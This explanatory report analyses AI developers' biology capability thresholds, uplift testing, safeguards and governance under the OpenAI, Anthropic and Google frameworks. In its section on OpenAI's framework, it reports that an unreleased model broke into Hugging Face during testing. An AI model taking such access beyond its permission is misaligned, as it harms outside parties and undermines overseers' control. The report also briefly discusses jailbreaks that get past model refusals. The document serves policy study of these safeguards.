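# Biology capability thresholds: what AI developers state, what they leave out, and what they are committed to

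## What a capability determination for biology is

A capability determination is an AI developer's judgment of whether one of its models has reached a level of ability that the developer earlier defined as dangerous. In biology, that ability is helping people develop biological weapons. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI determined that its new models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both meet its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, a determination that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company not to release a High model until it has strong enough safeguards.

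The *Preparedness Framework* is a safety framework, a published policy in which a developer links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, issued its first in September 2023 and built it from what it calls if-then commitments, which require stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of capability. By May 2025 there were enough of these policies to compare, and *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, compares the biology thresholds of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies wrote their frameworks voluntarily, but lawmakers have since borrowed from them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws that build on such frameworks.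 OpenAI (2026) addresses the Californian and European requirements in a separate document and keeps its own framework as the basis.

### Dual use, and two different worries

Much of biology is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge can help or harm. For example, a student whose yeast culture keeps dying might give a model her notes, and the model might find the step where she overheated the mixture. This is harmless, and developers want to offer this kind of help. But the same skill of finding the fault in a failed experiment also applies to work with dangerous organisms. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, says in *Artificial intelligence* in The Irish Times that the information that goes into a bioweapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine. A developer therefore cannot easily remove the dangerous ability and keep the useful one,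 so it has to decide how much ability calls for protection.

Developers have settled on two worries. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) mentions both: people with minimal expertise might recreate known biological threats, and highly skilled people might get help creating weapons. In developers' policies, a "novice" is someone with basic technical training but no specialist skill in the relevant field, so the term excludes people who have never studied any science.

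Help for novices and help for experts should be kept separate because they raise the danger in different ways. Help for novices increases the number of people who could try something that only specialists can do now, and OpenAI associates it with more likely and more frequent attacks using known agents. Help for experts adds hardly anyone to that number, but it could lead to a new agent against which society has few defences ready, which OpenAI says could cause millions of deaths. The Frontier Model Forum found full agreement among its members only on the first concern, though several also watch for the second.

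Neither worry is a forecast. The Forum cautions that information may not be enough, since an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. In an article The Irish Times republished from the Financial Times, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman says scientists have not yet reached a consensus on the level of risk. The worry about experts is no longer purely hypothetical. In September 2026, CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* that the company had blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support" weapons development. The quoted phrase is Anthropic's, and it does not mean that anyone was building a weapon.

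### From framework to system card

A determination starts with the safety framework, where the developer sets a capability threshold, which is a written description of the level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. The amount of computation used in training is easier to measure than ability, but as the Frontier Model Forum explains, it is an imperfect guide to danger. The probability of a catastrophe would be the most direct measure, but nobody can estimate it reliably. Ability is appealing mostly because it is a better guide to danger than computation and easier to assess than the probability of a catastrophe.

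OpenAI has a High threshold, which covers the worry about novices, and a Critical threshold above it, which mainly covers experts and new threats. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) draws a similar line between "non-novel" and "novel" weapons. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds "critical capability levels", and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. Developers revise these policies, so anyone who checks a determination has to find the version that was in force on the day it was made. Anthropic (2026), for example, lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026. The eighth revised the threshold for novel weapons, and a ninth version took effect in July.

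Next, staff test the model. OpenAI runs automated tests on every release that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold its existing safeguards do not already cover. If the results leave doubt, it can order a "deep dive", such as having experts try to get harmful help from the model, an assessment by an outside organisation, or a study in a working laboratory (a "wet lab").

The results go into a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can determine whether the model has crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a deep dive first. OpenAI describes the determination as drawing on the test results and on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so the group does not apply a fixed formula. If the group finds that the model has crossed the threshold, it also recommends safeguards.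 OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

At Anthropic, experts draft a Risk Report, colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models impose much of the risk anyway. At both companies, the people who decide work for the company that is waiting to release the product.

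At OpenAI, a High capability determination calls for safeguards against misuse before release and security against theft of the model. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests, runs monitors that block suspicious exchanges, and suspends accounts. The framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging separately whether these measures are good enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses looser wording, under which the company's determinations about its protections "may be reviewed" with the group.

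The last link is the system card, the report published with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the training data, the biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement tests, and the safeguards. OpenAI has committed to publishing the scope of its testing, the evaluations in each category and its reasons for releasing the model, though it reserves the right to redact or summarise. Anthropic also publishes system cards, but its current policy puts much of the argument about risk in its Risk Reports, which appear every three to six months regardless of when models are released.

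### What the tests try to capture

Uplift is the extra success a person has with the model compared with a stated baseline. The researcher Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, says the test for novices is whether they perform better with the model than with internet resources alone. Suppose that 100 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task with internet search, and 10 of them finish it. Another 100 have the model as well, and 25 finish. The uplift is 15 percentage points, or a success rate two and a half times as high. If the first group also had last year's chatbot and 20 of them finished, the uplift would drop to 5 points, although the new model would be just as capable. So a claim about uplift means little until the developer names the baseline. Deciding how much uplift is too much is even harder. The Frontier Model Forum notes that every member's threshold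 depends on a word like "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and that the companies have no agreed definition of it.

Much of the testing concerns tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and rarely write down, such as how vigorously to shake a tube or what a healthy culture looks like. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI hypothesises that learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main bottlenecks for a novice, and it chooses its tests for the High threshold accordingly. This hypothesis is reasonable but may be incomplete. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, and the think tank RAND reviewed transcripts from a 2025 laboratory study and found that the models often gave wrong advice. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of their analysis, missing tacit knowledge was apparently not the only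 thing holding the novices back.

A released model often refuses hazardous questions, and ordinary marking counts a refusal as a wrong answer. The effect can be large. On one test of tacit knowledge, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 63% under ordinary marking and 90% when it counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as successes. Developers therefore also test a helpful-only model, a version without the refusal training, because a determined attacker may find a way past the refusals to the underlying ability. Outside testers sometimes get similar access. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio had access to an unreleased variant with no biological safeguards. Even then, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability, because better prompting or tools might bring out more.

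### Passing a test and reaching a threshold

Developers can't directly test whether someone could build a bioweapon with a model's help. As Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, says in a Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times, "you can't test someone actually building a bioweapon". Developers test for related abilities instead, and for many of these tests they set an indicative threshold, which is a score they treat as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. The capability threshold itself is a description of what people could do with the model. The two are easy to confuse because both are called thresholds and a system card may discuss them in the same paragraph.

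An invented example illustrates the gap. A company has a model named Heron, and its framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. One of the company's tests has 100 written questions about why ordinary laboratory procedures went wrong. Four out of five specialists who take the test score below 40, so the company makes 40 its indicative threshold, and Heron scores 55.

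The company now knows that Heron answers these questions better than most specialists do, but not whether a novice would get further with Heron than with a search engine. Whoever wrote the questions knew which details mattered and included them, whereas a novice at the bench may never notice the detail that explains a failure. Heron also got 45 questions wrong, and a novice would struggle to tell the good advice from the bad. Someone also still has to do the work by hand. Perhaps none of this would matter much, and a patient novice would do very well with a few weeks of back-and-forth, but the company can't tell from the score.

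A low score doesn't prove that a model is safe either. If Heron had scored 35, the cause might have been poor prompting, or Heron might help novices in ways the test doesn't measure. OpenAI, though, gives low scores more weight than high ones. If the automated tests stay under their indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. Scores above the indicative thresholds show only that the model "may have reached" the capability threshold.

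A precautionary determination is a decision to apply the safeguards for a threshold without concluding that the model has reached it. OpenAI made one when it released GPT-5. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, but applied the High safeguards anyway. GPT-6 Astra later scored above the indicative thresholds on three of the four tests for the High threshold. OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High, and added that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

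The card does not explain why three out of four was enough, or whether two would have been. The field has no standard answer. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to rely on several kinds of evidence together and concedes that nobody yet knows which combination is sufficient. Anthropic writes in its policy that it currently cannot give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

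When a system card gives a capability determination for biology, what can a reader hold the developer to if the threshold is written down, if its wording is vague, or if no threshold is stated?

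## What a threshold statement says, part by part

Readers can hold a developer only to the wording of its threshold, and most biology thresholds are a single sentence. That sentence has to cover six things: who gets the help, what that person could have done without the model, how much help counts, what the person achieves with it, how likely or how severe the harm has to be, and what evidence shows that the threshold has been met. If the developer leaves one out, its staff have to decide it later, when the model is finished and due for release.

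### The thresholds in force

Under its April 2025 thresholds, OpenAI treats a model as High in biology if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means that help counts only if the novice would otherwise have lacked it. OpenAI's baseline for comparison is a person with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

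A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold in either of two ways. It could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's most dangerous class. Or, when connected to tools and equipment, it could complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat, whether new or already "regulated", without human intervention. The High threshold also covers chemical threats, but OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as the indicator for the whole category.

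OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company's first version, graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical. The 2025 version keeps only the top two grades, so the label no longer distinguishes a model just short of High from one far below it.

The text may change soon. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI considered the framework a poor fit for the systems it now builds. The reasons were about cybersecurity. OpenAI's Astra model had come close to the Critical level in that area, and during testing an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI has kept using the existing thresholds. Its *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity under the same framework, and its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), from October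 30, still lists biology tests under the Preparedness heading.

Anthropic has two thresholds in the policy that took effect on July 8, 2026, both in a table of recommendations for the whole industry. The threshold for non-novel weapons covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them. The weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

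The threshold for novel weapons is longer and more exact. It covers models that can replace the scarce experts a weapons programme would otherwise have to recruit, so that a well-resourced team could get from design to deployment without them. Anthropic explains the terms in footnotes. The team might have millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programmes, and the scarce experts belong to a group of perhaps a few hundred people. The weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. "Otherwise" refers, for example, to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

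Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a critical level and a lower, tracked level. A model reaches the critical level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift in certain reference scenarios, "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". It reaches the tracked level if the uplift results in a material risk of attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm. Both levels cover radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical and biological ones, and both measure uplift against a baseline without generative AI. Google has no separate threshold for experts or new threats. Its additional level, the tracked one, applies to weaker models, whereas the additional levels at OpenAI and Anthropic apply to stronger ones.

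| Part | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is helped | High: people with a basic relevant technical background. Critical: experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Non-novel: people with a basic technical background. Novel: a well-resourced team | Both levels: actors with low to medium resources |
| Baseline | High: unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Critical: none stated | Non-novel: none stated. Novel: a world with the best AI models of 2023 | Both levels: a world without generative AI |
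| How much help | High: "meaningful" help that enables. Critical: enough to enable an expert, or full autonomy | Non-novel: "significantly help". Novel: replaces a world-leading specialist | Any uplift that produces the harm described below |
| Outcome | High: creating a known threat. Critical: developing a new threat, or making a regulated or new one autonomously | Non-novel: creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it. Novel: designing and deploying a new one | Uplift in "reference scenarios" |
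| Harm | High: more likely and more frequent attacks. Critical: possibly millions of deaths | Non-novel: serious potential for catastrophe. Novel: comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Critical level: severe. Tracked level: significant but not severe |
| Evidence | Test results and holistic judgment | Analysis and argument, with no tests named in advance | Early warning tests, expert assessments and other information |

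OpenAI's entries in the row on harm come from a separate column headed "associated risk", so they describe what might follow from the capability and are not conditions the model has to meet. Anthropic and Google include the harm in the threshold itself. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but that definition is in a footnote to the framework's introduction.

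Google's version is ambiguous because "at severe scale" could describe either the attack or the expected harm that the model adds. Expected harm is the damage an event would do multiplied by its probability. Suppose an attack would kill 10,000 people, and a model raises its yearly probability from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Expected deaths rise by one a year. The model reaches the critical level if the phrase describes the attack, but falls far short of it if the phrase describes the added harm.

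### How the wording has moved

Anthropic's earlier thresholds were called CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic assessed CBRN-3 by comparing what attackers could do with full access to the model to what they could do with the online resources available in 2023. It assumed the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that this comparison is hard to make in practice. The current threshold for non-novel weapons doesn't include the 2023 baseline or the one-year limit.

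Anthropic's 2025 policy worded CBRN-3 in two ways, and the small difference could matter. The summary table used "create/obtain and deploy", while a detailed appendix used "obtaining, producing, or deploying". With "or", help with producing weapons was enough to meet the threshold, even without help deploying them. The current policy keeps the "and". Anthropic may not have intended the difference, but an outsider who wants to check a determination can rely only on the wording.

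CBRN-4 was about state weapons programmes with moderate resources. Anthropic defined it as raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed team, and gave substantial acceleration of existing work as one example. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons again, saying the change was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on a website that tracks changes to companies' published terms, reports that the earlier text described help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and that Anthropic called the revision a clarification.

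The new threshold is probably harder to reach than the old one. A model that halves the time such a team needs has helped it, but has not replaced a world-leading specialist. The new threshold is also easier to apply, because a panel of biologists could at least debate whether a model does a particular specialist's job. Debating whether a team has received assistance is pointless, since any useful tool assists.

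In May 2025, Google's threshold was about significantly assisting a "low-resourced actor" with dual-use scientific protocols, resulting in a substantial increase in the actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. The current wording extends to actors with more resources and drops both "significantly" and "substantial". It now relies on "severe" to set the level of the threshold.

### What the developers agree on

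The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety thresholds describes four types, based on capability, computing power, the probability of a catastrophe, and outcomes. An outcome-based threshold describes a scenario, such as a non-expert making a weapon with the model's help, and the developer then assesses how much the model would contribute to it. Scenarios are closer to the harm people fear, but the Forum warns that complete and realistic ones are hard to write. In practice, the types overlap. Google's critical level includes a capability, a set of scenarios and an expected harm, so it is the closest of the three companies' thresholds to a statement of risk, though it gives no quantity.

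The brief also gives the wording that three more companies, including Meta and Amazon, used in May 2025. Meta described an outcome in which small cells of people with low or moderate skill become able to "succeed at complex chemical and biological workflows". In another Meta scenario, they consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols. Amazon asked whether a non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon with the model, beyond what other public research and tools would allow.

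Microsoft had three grades, which don't match OpenAI's. Microsoft rated a model High if it gave meaningful uplift to someone with a science or engineering education who wanted to develop and deliver a known threat, and Critical if it significantly lowered the barriers for a low-skilled person. OpenAI's Critical threshold doesn't mention people less skilled than its novices, so the two companies could call a model Critical for nearly opposite reasons.

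The Forum nevertheless found "slight variations on the same core" threshold at all six companies. It describes the common threshold roughly as a model significantly enabling people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum consulted academics and government participants as well as its members, and the texts in its appendix mostly support this finding.

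The companies agree on whom to worry about, but not on much else. Besides the undefined adjectives, the Forum lists the baseline and the reliability of the result as points on which thresholds differ or remain unclear. Its own explanation of the common threshold is also looser than some of the texts it summarises. Under that explanation, a model meets the threshold if it meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that a low-skilled attacker traditionally needs, so saving time alone might be enough. Under Amazon's threshold, saving time would not have been enough unless the attacker could also produce and deploy the weapon reliably.

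### What "meaningful" excludes

On its own, "meaningful" excludes only help that makes no difference, such as a definition the novice could have found in any textbook, and "counterfactual" already excludes that. Other words in OpenAI's sentence narrow the threshold far more. "Novice" excludes help that only a trained virologist could use. "Known" excludes new agents, and "create" excludes a conversation that leaves someone better informed but no closer to making an agent.

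"Enables" is less clear. It might mean that a typical novice would succeed with the model and fail without it, or that a few more novices would succeed out of a great many. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 framework, objects that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If a million people have the relevant background, those readings mean 100 people and a million people. Both fit OpenAI's sentence, and even 100 more people able to create a biological threat would worry most readers.

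According to the same critique, misuse of this kind is relatively low-stakes when a company runs the model on its own servers, because small incidents would probably come to light before large ones and the company could then withdraw the model. That may be right, but it concerns what happens after release and doesn't establish whether a given model is High.

Other companies' adjectives are equally vague, and nobody can say whether Amazon's "material uplift" was more or less than OpenAI's "meaningful" assistance. Anthropic acknowledged the problem in 2025, writing that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold and that it kept a current list of the capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. It treated the list as sensitive and planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Forum. There are good reasons to keep such a list private, but it meant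 that only insiders could look up what "significantly" meant.

### Why the baseline year matters

A person with the tools of 2021 has search engines, journals and instructional videos but no capable chatbot, because ChatGPT came out in late 2022. OpenAI's use of 2021 as the baseline means it counts everything a model contributes, not just its improvement over the previous year's model.

Suppose 10 out of 100 novices can finish a harmless laboratory task with the tools of 2021, and five successive models each raise that number by 4, bringing it to 30. A company that compares each model with its predecessor finds an uplift of 4 points each time and might reasonably call it minor, even though the total uplift since 2021 is 20 points and the success rate has tripled. The Forum calls this problem a "shifting goalpost", and it is the main argument for comparing every model with a fixed year.

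The comparison also excludes rival models. If a competitor already offers a free model that brings 29 novices out of 100 to success, OpenAI's fifth model is still 20 points above the baseline. A developer can't argue that its model is below the High threshold by pointing to what others have released, and later progress elsewhere can't move a model back below it. Once a company has one High model, every later model that is at least as able in biology will also be High, and readers will gradually stop learning anything new from the classification.

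The Forum objects that a baseline tied to a fixed year may become too rigid as risk across the whole field changes. This is reasonable, because once the rival's free model is on the market, holding back a model that helps one more novice in a hundred protects very few people. In 2025, Amazon and Meta used currently available tools as their baseline, which accounts for this change but means the baseline shifts as new tools are released.

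Google's arrangement seems better than either. It excludes generative AI when assessing whether a model has reached the critical level, and considers other companies' models only later, when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Whether a model has reached the level therefore depends on the model itself, and anyone who thinks Google gives rivals too much weight can dispute the risk decision separately.

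OpenAI's baseline is also difficult to reproduce in an experiment, because nobody can give a control group the internet of 2021. Today's search engines return AI-written answers, and even with those switched off, the web has five more years of papers and tutorials. A control group using it will probably do better than its 2021 counterpart would have, which makes the model's uplift look smaller than OpenAI's definition implies. "Unlimited access" also makes the uplift look smaller, since few real novices have access to every journal and database. Google's baseline is easier to reproduce, because the researchers only have to take generative AI away.

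OpenAI's framework also mentions 2021 in its rule for which dangers to track. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that the people in question could not have brought it about at that scale or cost with existing tools, for example those of 2021. OpenAI must therefore assume that novices with the old tools would nearly always have failed to create a biological threat. If so, almost every novice who succeeds with a model counts as uplift, and it is again unclear how many must succeed to meet the threshold.

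### One model under three wordings

Suppose a company knew everything it wanted to know about a hypothetical model named Curlew. Of 100 people with a science degree and a modest budget, 2 could create a certain known biological threat using either the tools of 2021 or today's internet without AI. With Curlew, 12 could, compared with 11 using a rival's free model. Curlew doesn't help with deploying any threat, and this one could injure dozens of people but not thousands.

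Curlew is High under OpenAI's wording, because the people are novices, the threat is known, and six times as many of them can create it. The sentence doesn't limit "threats" to those that could kill or gravely injure thousands. Someone at the company could reasonably object that this limit is implied, since the framework as a whole is about severe harm.

Curlew doesn't meet two of the requirements in Anthropic's current wording. It doesn't help anyone deploy a weapon, and the weapon doesn't have the potential to cause a catastrophe. The same model would have had a good chance of reaching the threshold under the detailed 2025 wording of CBRN-3, because that wording used "or".

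Google would probably place Curlew at the tracked level. The possible harm isn't severe, which rules out the critical level, but dozens of injuries might well be "significant". Curlew has now received three different verdicts based on the same facts.

Next, suppose the threat could kill many thousands and Curlew also helps with deployment. Curlew is still High under OpenAI's threshold, and Google now has a strong case for placing it at the critical level. Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons doesn't state a baseline, and the result depends on which one is used. With Curlew, 10 more people in every 100 succeed than would without any AI, but only 1 more than would with the free rival, and the company could say that this isn't significant help. The old reference to 2023 would have ruled out that argument.

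The thresholds also differ in whose use of the model they cover. The members of a rich sect who have some college biology are novices for OpenAI and have the basic technical background that Anthropic requires, but they may have too many resources to fit Google's threshold, which describes a low-resourced actor. A virologist with no money fits Google's description, but she is not a novice, so help that lets only someone like her create a known threat doesn't count towards High at OpenAI.

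A model much stronger than Curlew would cross all three thresholds, and a much weaker one would cross none. The differences in wording matter for models near the thresholds, where a company has the most freedom to decide whether a model has crossed them.

### Words or numbers

None of the companies discussed here puts a figure on how much help to a would-be attacker is too much, though their frameworks contain many other numbers. OpenAI cites thousands of deaths and a baseline year, and Anthropic cites millions of dollars and hundreds of specialists.

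Companies are more willing to give numbers for AI research than for biology. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a model that brings about a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress. The difference is probably because a company can observe its own research. Google writes that it may use information about its own progress to judge these thresholds, and no company has comparable information about biological attacks.

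Anthropic has made the fullest case for stating thresholds in words. Its first policy relied on tests chosen in advance. The company dropped them in October 2024 because such tests may miss emerging risks or be stricter than the danger warrants, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also gave up a sixfold safety buffer between current models and the threshold, after admitting that its techniques could not give confident predictions about the buffer.

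Numerical thresholds can also be open to dispute. Anthropic reworded its research threshold in April 2026 because readers could take "doubling" to refer to either AI progress or researchers' productivity. It revised the threshold again in July, saying the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The Forum complains that the adjectives make companies hard to compare, which is one reason to use numbers instead. A framework could, for example, set the line at a doubling of the share of novices who complete a harmless stand-in task, compared with novices using the same internet without generative AI. That figure would be arbitrary, and the study needed to test it would be slow and expensive. But critics could argue that the figure was too high, and a company whose study found a tripling would have to account for the result.

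The number has to be public for this to work. Google has internal "alert thresholds" that warn when a model may be nearing the critical level. These may draw on test results and expert assessments, but Google's framework doesn't give their values. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold.

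When a policy states a number, outsiders can see whether the developer misses it or changes it. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished its latest round three days late, and it then extended the interval to six months. The delay was trivial and the extension may have been wise. But if Anthropic's staff came to expect more of a model before they called its help "significant", the policy's wording would stay the same, and outsiders could not tell from it that the standard had changed.

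## What crossing a threshold obliges a developer to do

When a developer decides that a model has reached a biology threshold, its own framework sets out what must happen next, and the law in California and the European Union now adds requirements. These clauses vary widely in strength, so it helps to sort them into four grades.

A company usually states an intention with words like "aim to", "strive to" or "expect to", and it breaks no promise if it doesn't follow through. A public promise uses "will", so a company that fails to keep it has broken its word, though it may be nobody's job to check. A promise with a named procedure also specifies who has to do what, and by when or before which event, so an employee or outsider can see whether the step took place. A legal duty lets a regulator or court act against a company that doesn't comply.

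### What the companies promise

Once a model reaches the High threshold in biology, OpenAI promises to meet its High security standard for protecting the model from theft, and to have misuse safeguards ready before outside users get access. Work on the safeguards should start when a model looks likely to cross the threshold, even without a formal determination. For biology, OpenAI doesn't require the misuse safeguards for use inside the company.

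OpenAI staff then write a Safeguards Report, in which they list the ways the model could lead to severe harm, match each with a safeguard, and estimate the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard that leaves as much room for judgment as the word "meaningful" does in the threshold. OpenAI gives long lists of possible safeguards and ways to test them, such as paying outsiders to find jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals) or timing how fast staff fix a known one. It warns against treating the lists as a checklist. The framework contains no pass marks, because OpenAI sets one for each safeguard when it plans a release.

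OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership appoints the members of the group of safety leaders for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Under this procedure, the group will normally look at the evidence but can't stop a release.

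At Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The safeguards then have to be in place during development, even if the company never plans to release the model. In April 2025 the standard didn't exist yet. OpenAI would write it, and no outside body would judge whether it was strict enough, so the length of any halt is largely up to the company. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it was still using the same framework when it placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026. It released GPT-6.2 Astra two months later.

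For a model at its critical level, Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the deployment is safe enough. Google cannot release the model externally until "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. A model at the tracked level goes through a similar review without a safety case. In biology, Google requires neither review for internal use or further development, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. It can also skip the full capability assessment for very limited releases, such as to a few trusted testers, if the same unnamed function accepts the risk.

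Google has more discretion than OpenAI over safeguards. It can wait until a model reaches the critical level before choosing them. It recommends a degree of security in advance, based on a scale developed by RAND, but may settle for less if similar public models have weaker security, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) outweigh the risks. Google could therefore let anyone download a model that had reached the critical level without breaching its framework.

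The two companies also differ on disclosure. For a High model, OpenAI promises to publish a description of the safeguards in addition to what it publishes for any major release. Google only "aims to" share information with governments, and only if it judges that a model at the critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety".

Anthropic already carries out its duty for non-novel weapons. It promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, which it activated in May 2025. These include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security against theft. Anthropic expects these measures to keep small groups from becoming significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

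If a model reaches the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic promises to extend protections of at least the same strength to more kinds of use. It also promises to identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them. In its Risk Reports, the company must discuss whether it believes it has crossed each threshold. If it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed for biological risk, it must publish a separate analysis without waiting for the next report.

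### Rivals and amendments

A rival's release can change what OpenAI has to do about a High model. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the current version, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Such a release can't affect whether an OpenAI model is High, because the baseline is a person with the tools of 2021.

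To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that loosening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 out of 100 skilled attempts to get dangerous help, and a rival releases an equally able model whose safeguards stop 40. OpenAI could loosen its own safeguards until they stopped 60, but it would have to announce the change and give evidence that they were still more protective than the rival's. The condition about overall risk might be easy to meet, since anyone who failed with OpenAI's model could turn to the rival's. If the rival had no safeguards, almost any safeguard would be more protective. The requirement to announce the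 change is probably the most useful condition, because it is the only one that doesn't depend on OpenAI's own assessment.

Rivals can also affect the decision without this clause, because the Safety Advisory Group considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not commit to acknowledging this publicly. Taking account of a rival is hard to distinguish from adjusting the requirements, and OpenAI decides which of the two it is doing.

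Google has no special exception, because it always considers other public models' capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI's clause is stricter, since Google doesn't promise to announce when this has changed a decision or to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic requires more explanation. If it considers industry-wide AI risk high and goes ahead partly because competitors impose much of that risk anyway, it must use its Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with theirs, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what it has done to alert the public and seek regulation.

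Companies can also amend their frameworks. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and leadership decides, as it does on releases. Google sends new versions to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies". At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed.

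Anthropic's procedure is the most demanding, but the company amended its rewritten policy four times between April and July 2026. Some changes strengthened oversight, such as one in April that gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. A July change loosened a safeguard. Anthropic had promised to show the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, but it now promises to show them to at least 200 employees. It says some of the material is too sensitive for a growing company to circulate widely.

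An amendment can also remove a requirement that a company has trouble meeting. In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its first policy, including the late tests and some evaluations that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Its response to three of the four included changing or clarifying the policy. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and nobody outside the company would have known about them if it hadn't published the list. But checking whether a company keeps its promises requires looking at its amendments as well as its violations.

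### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic made the largest amendment so far on February 24, 2026, when it replaced its whole policy. It had described the old policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. GovAI points out that this commitment implied the company would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

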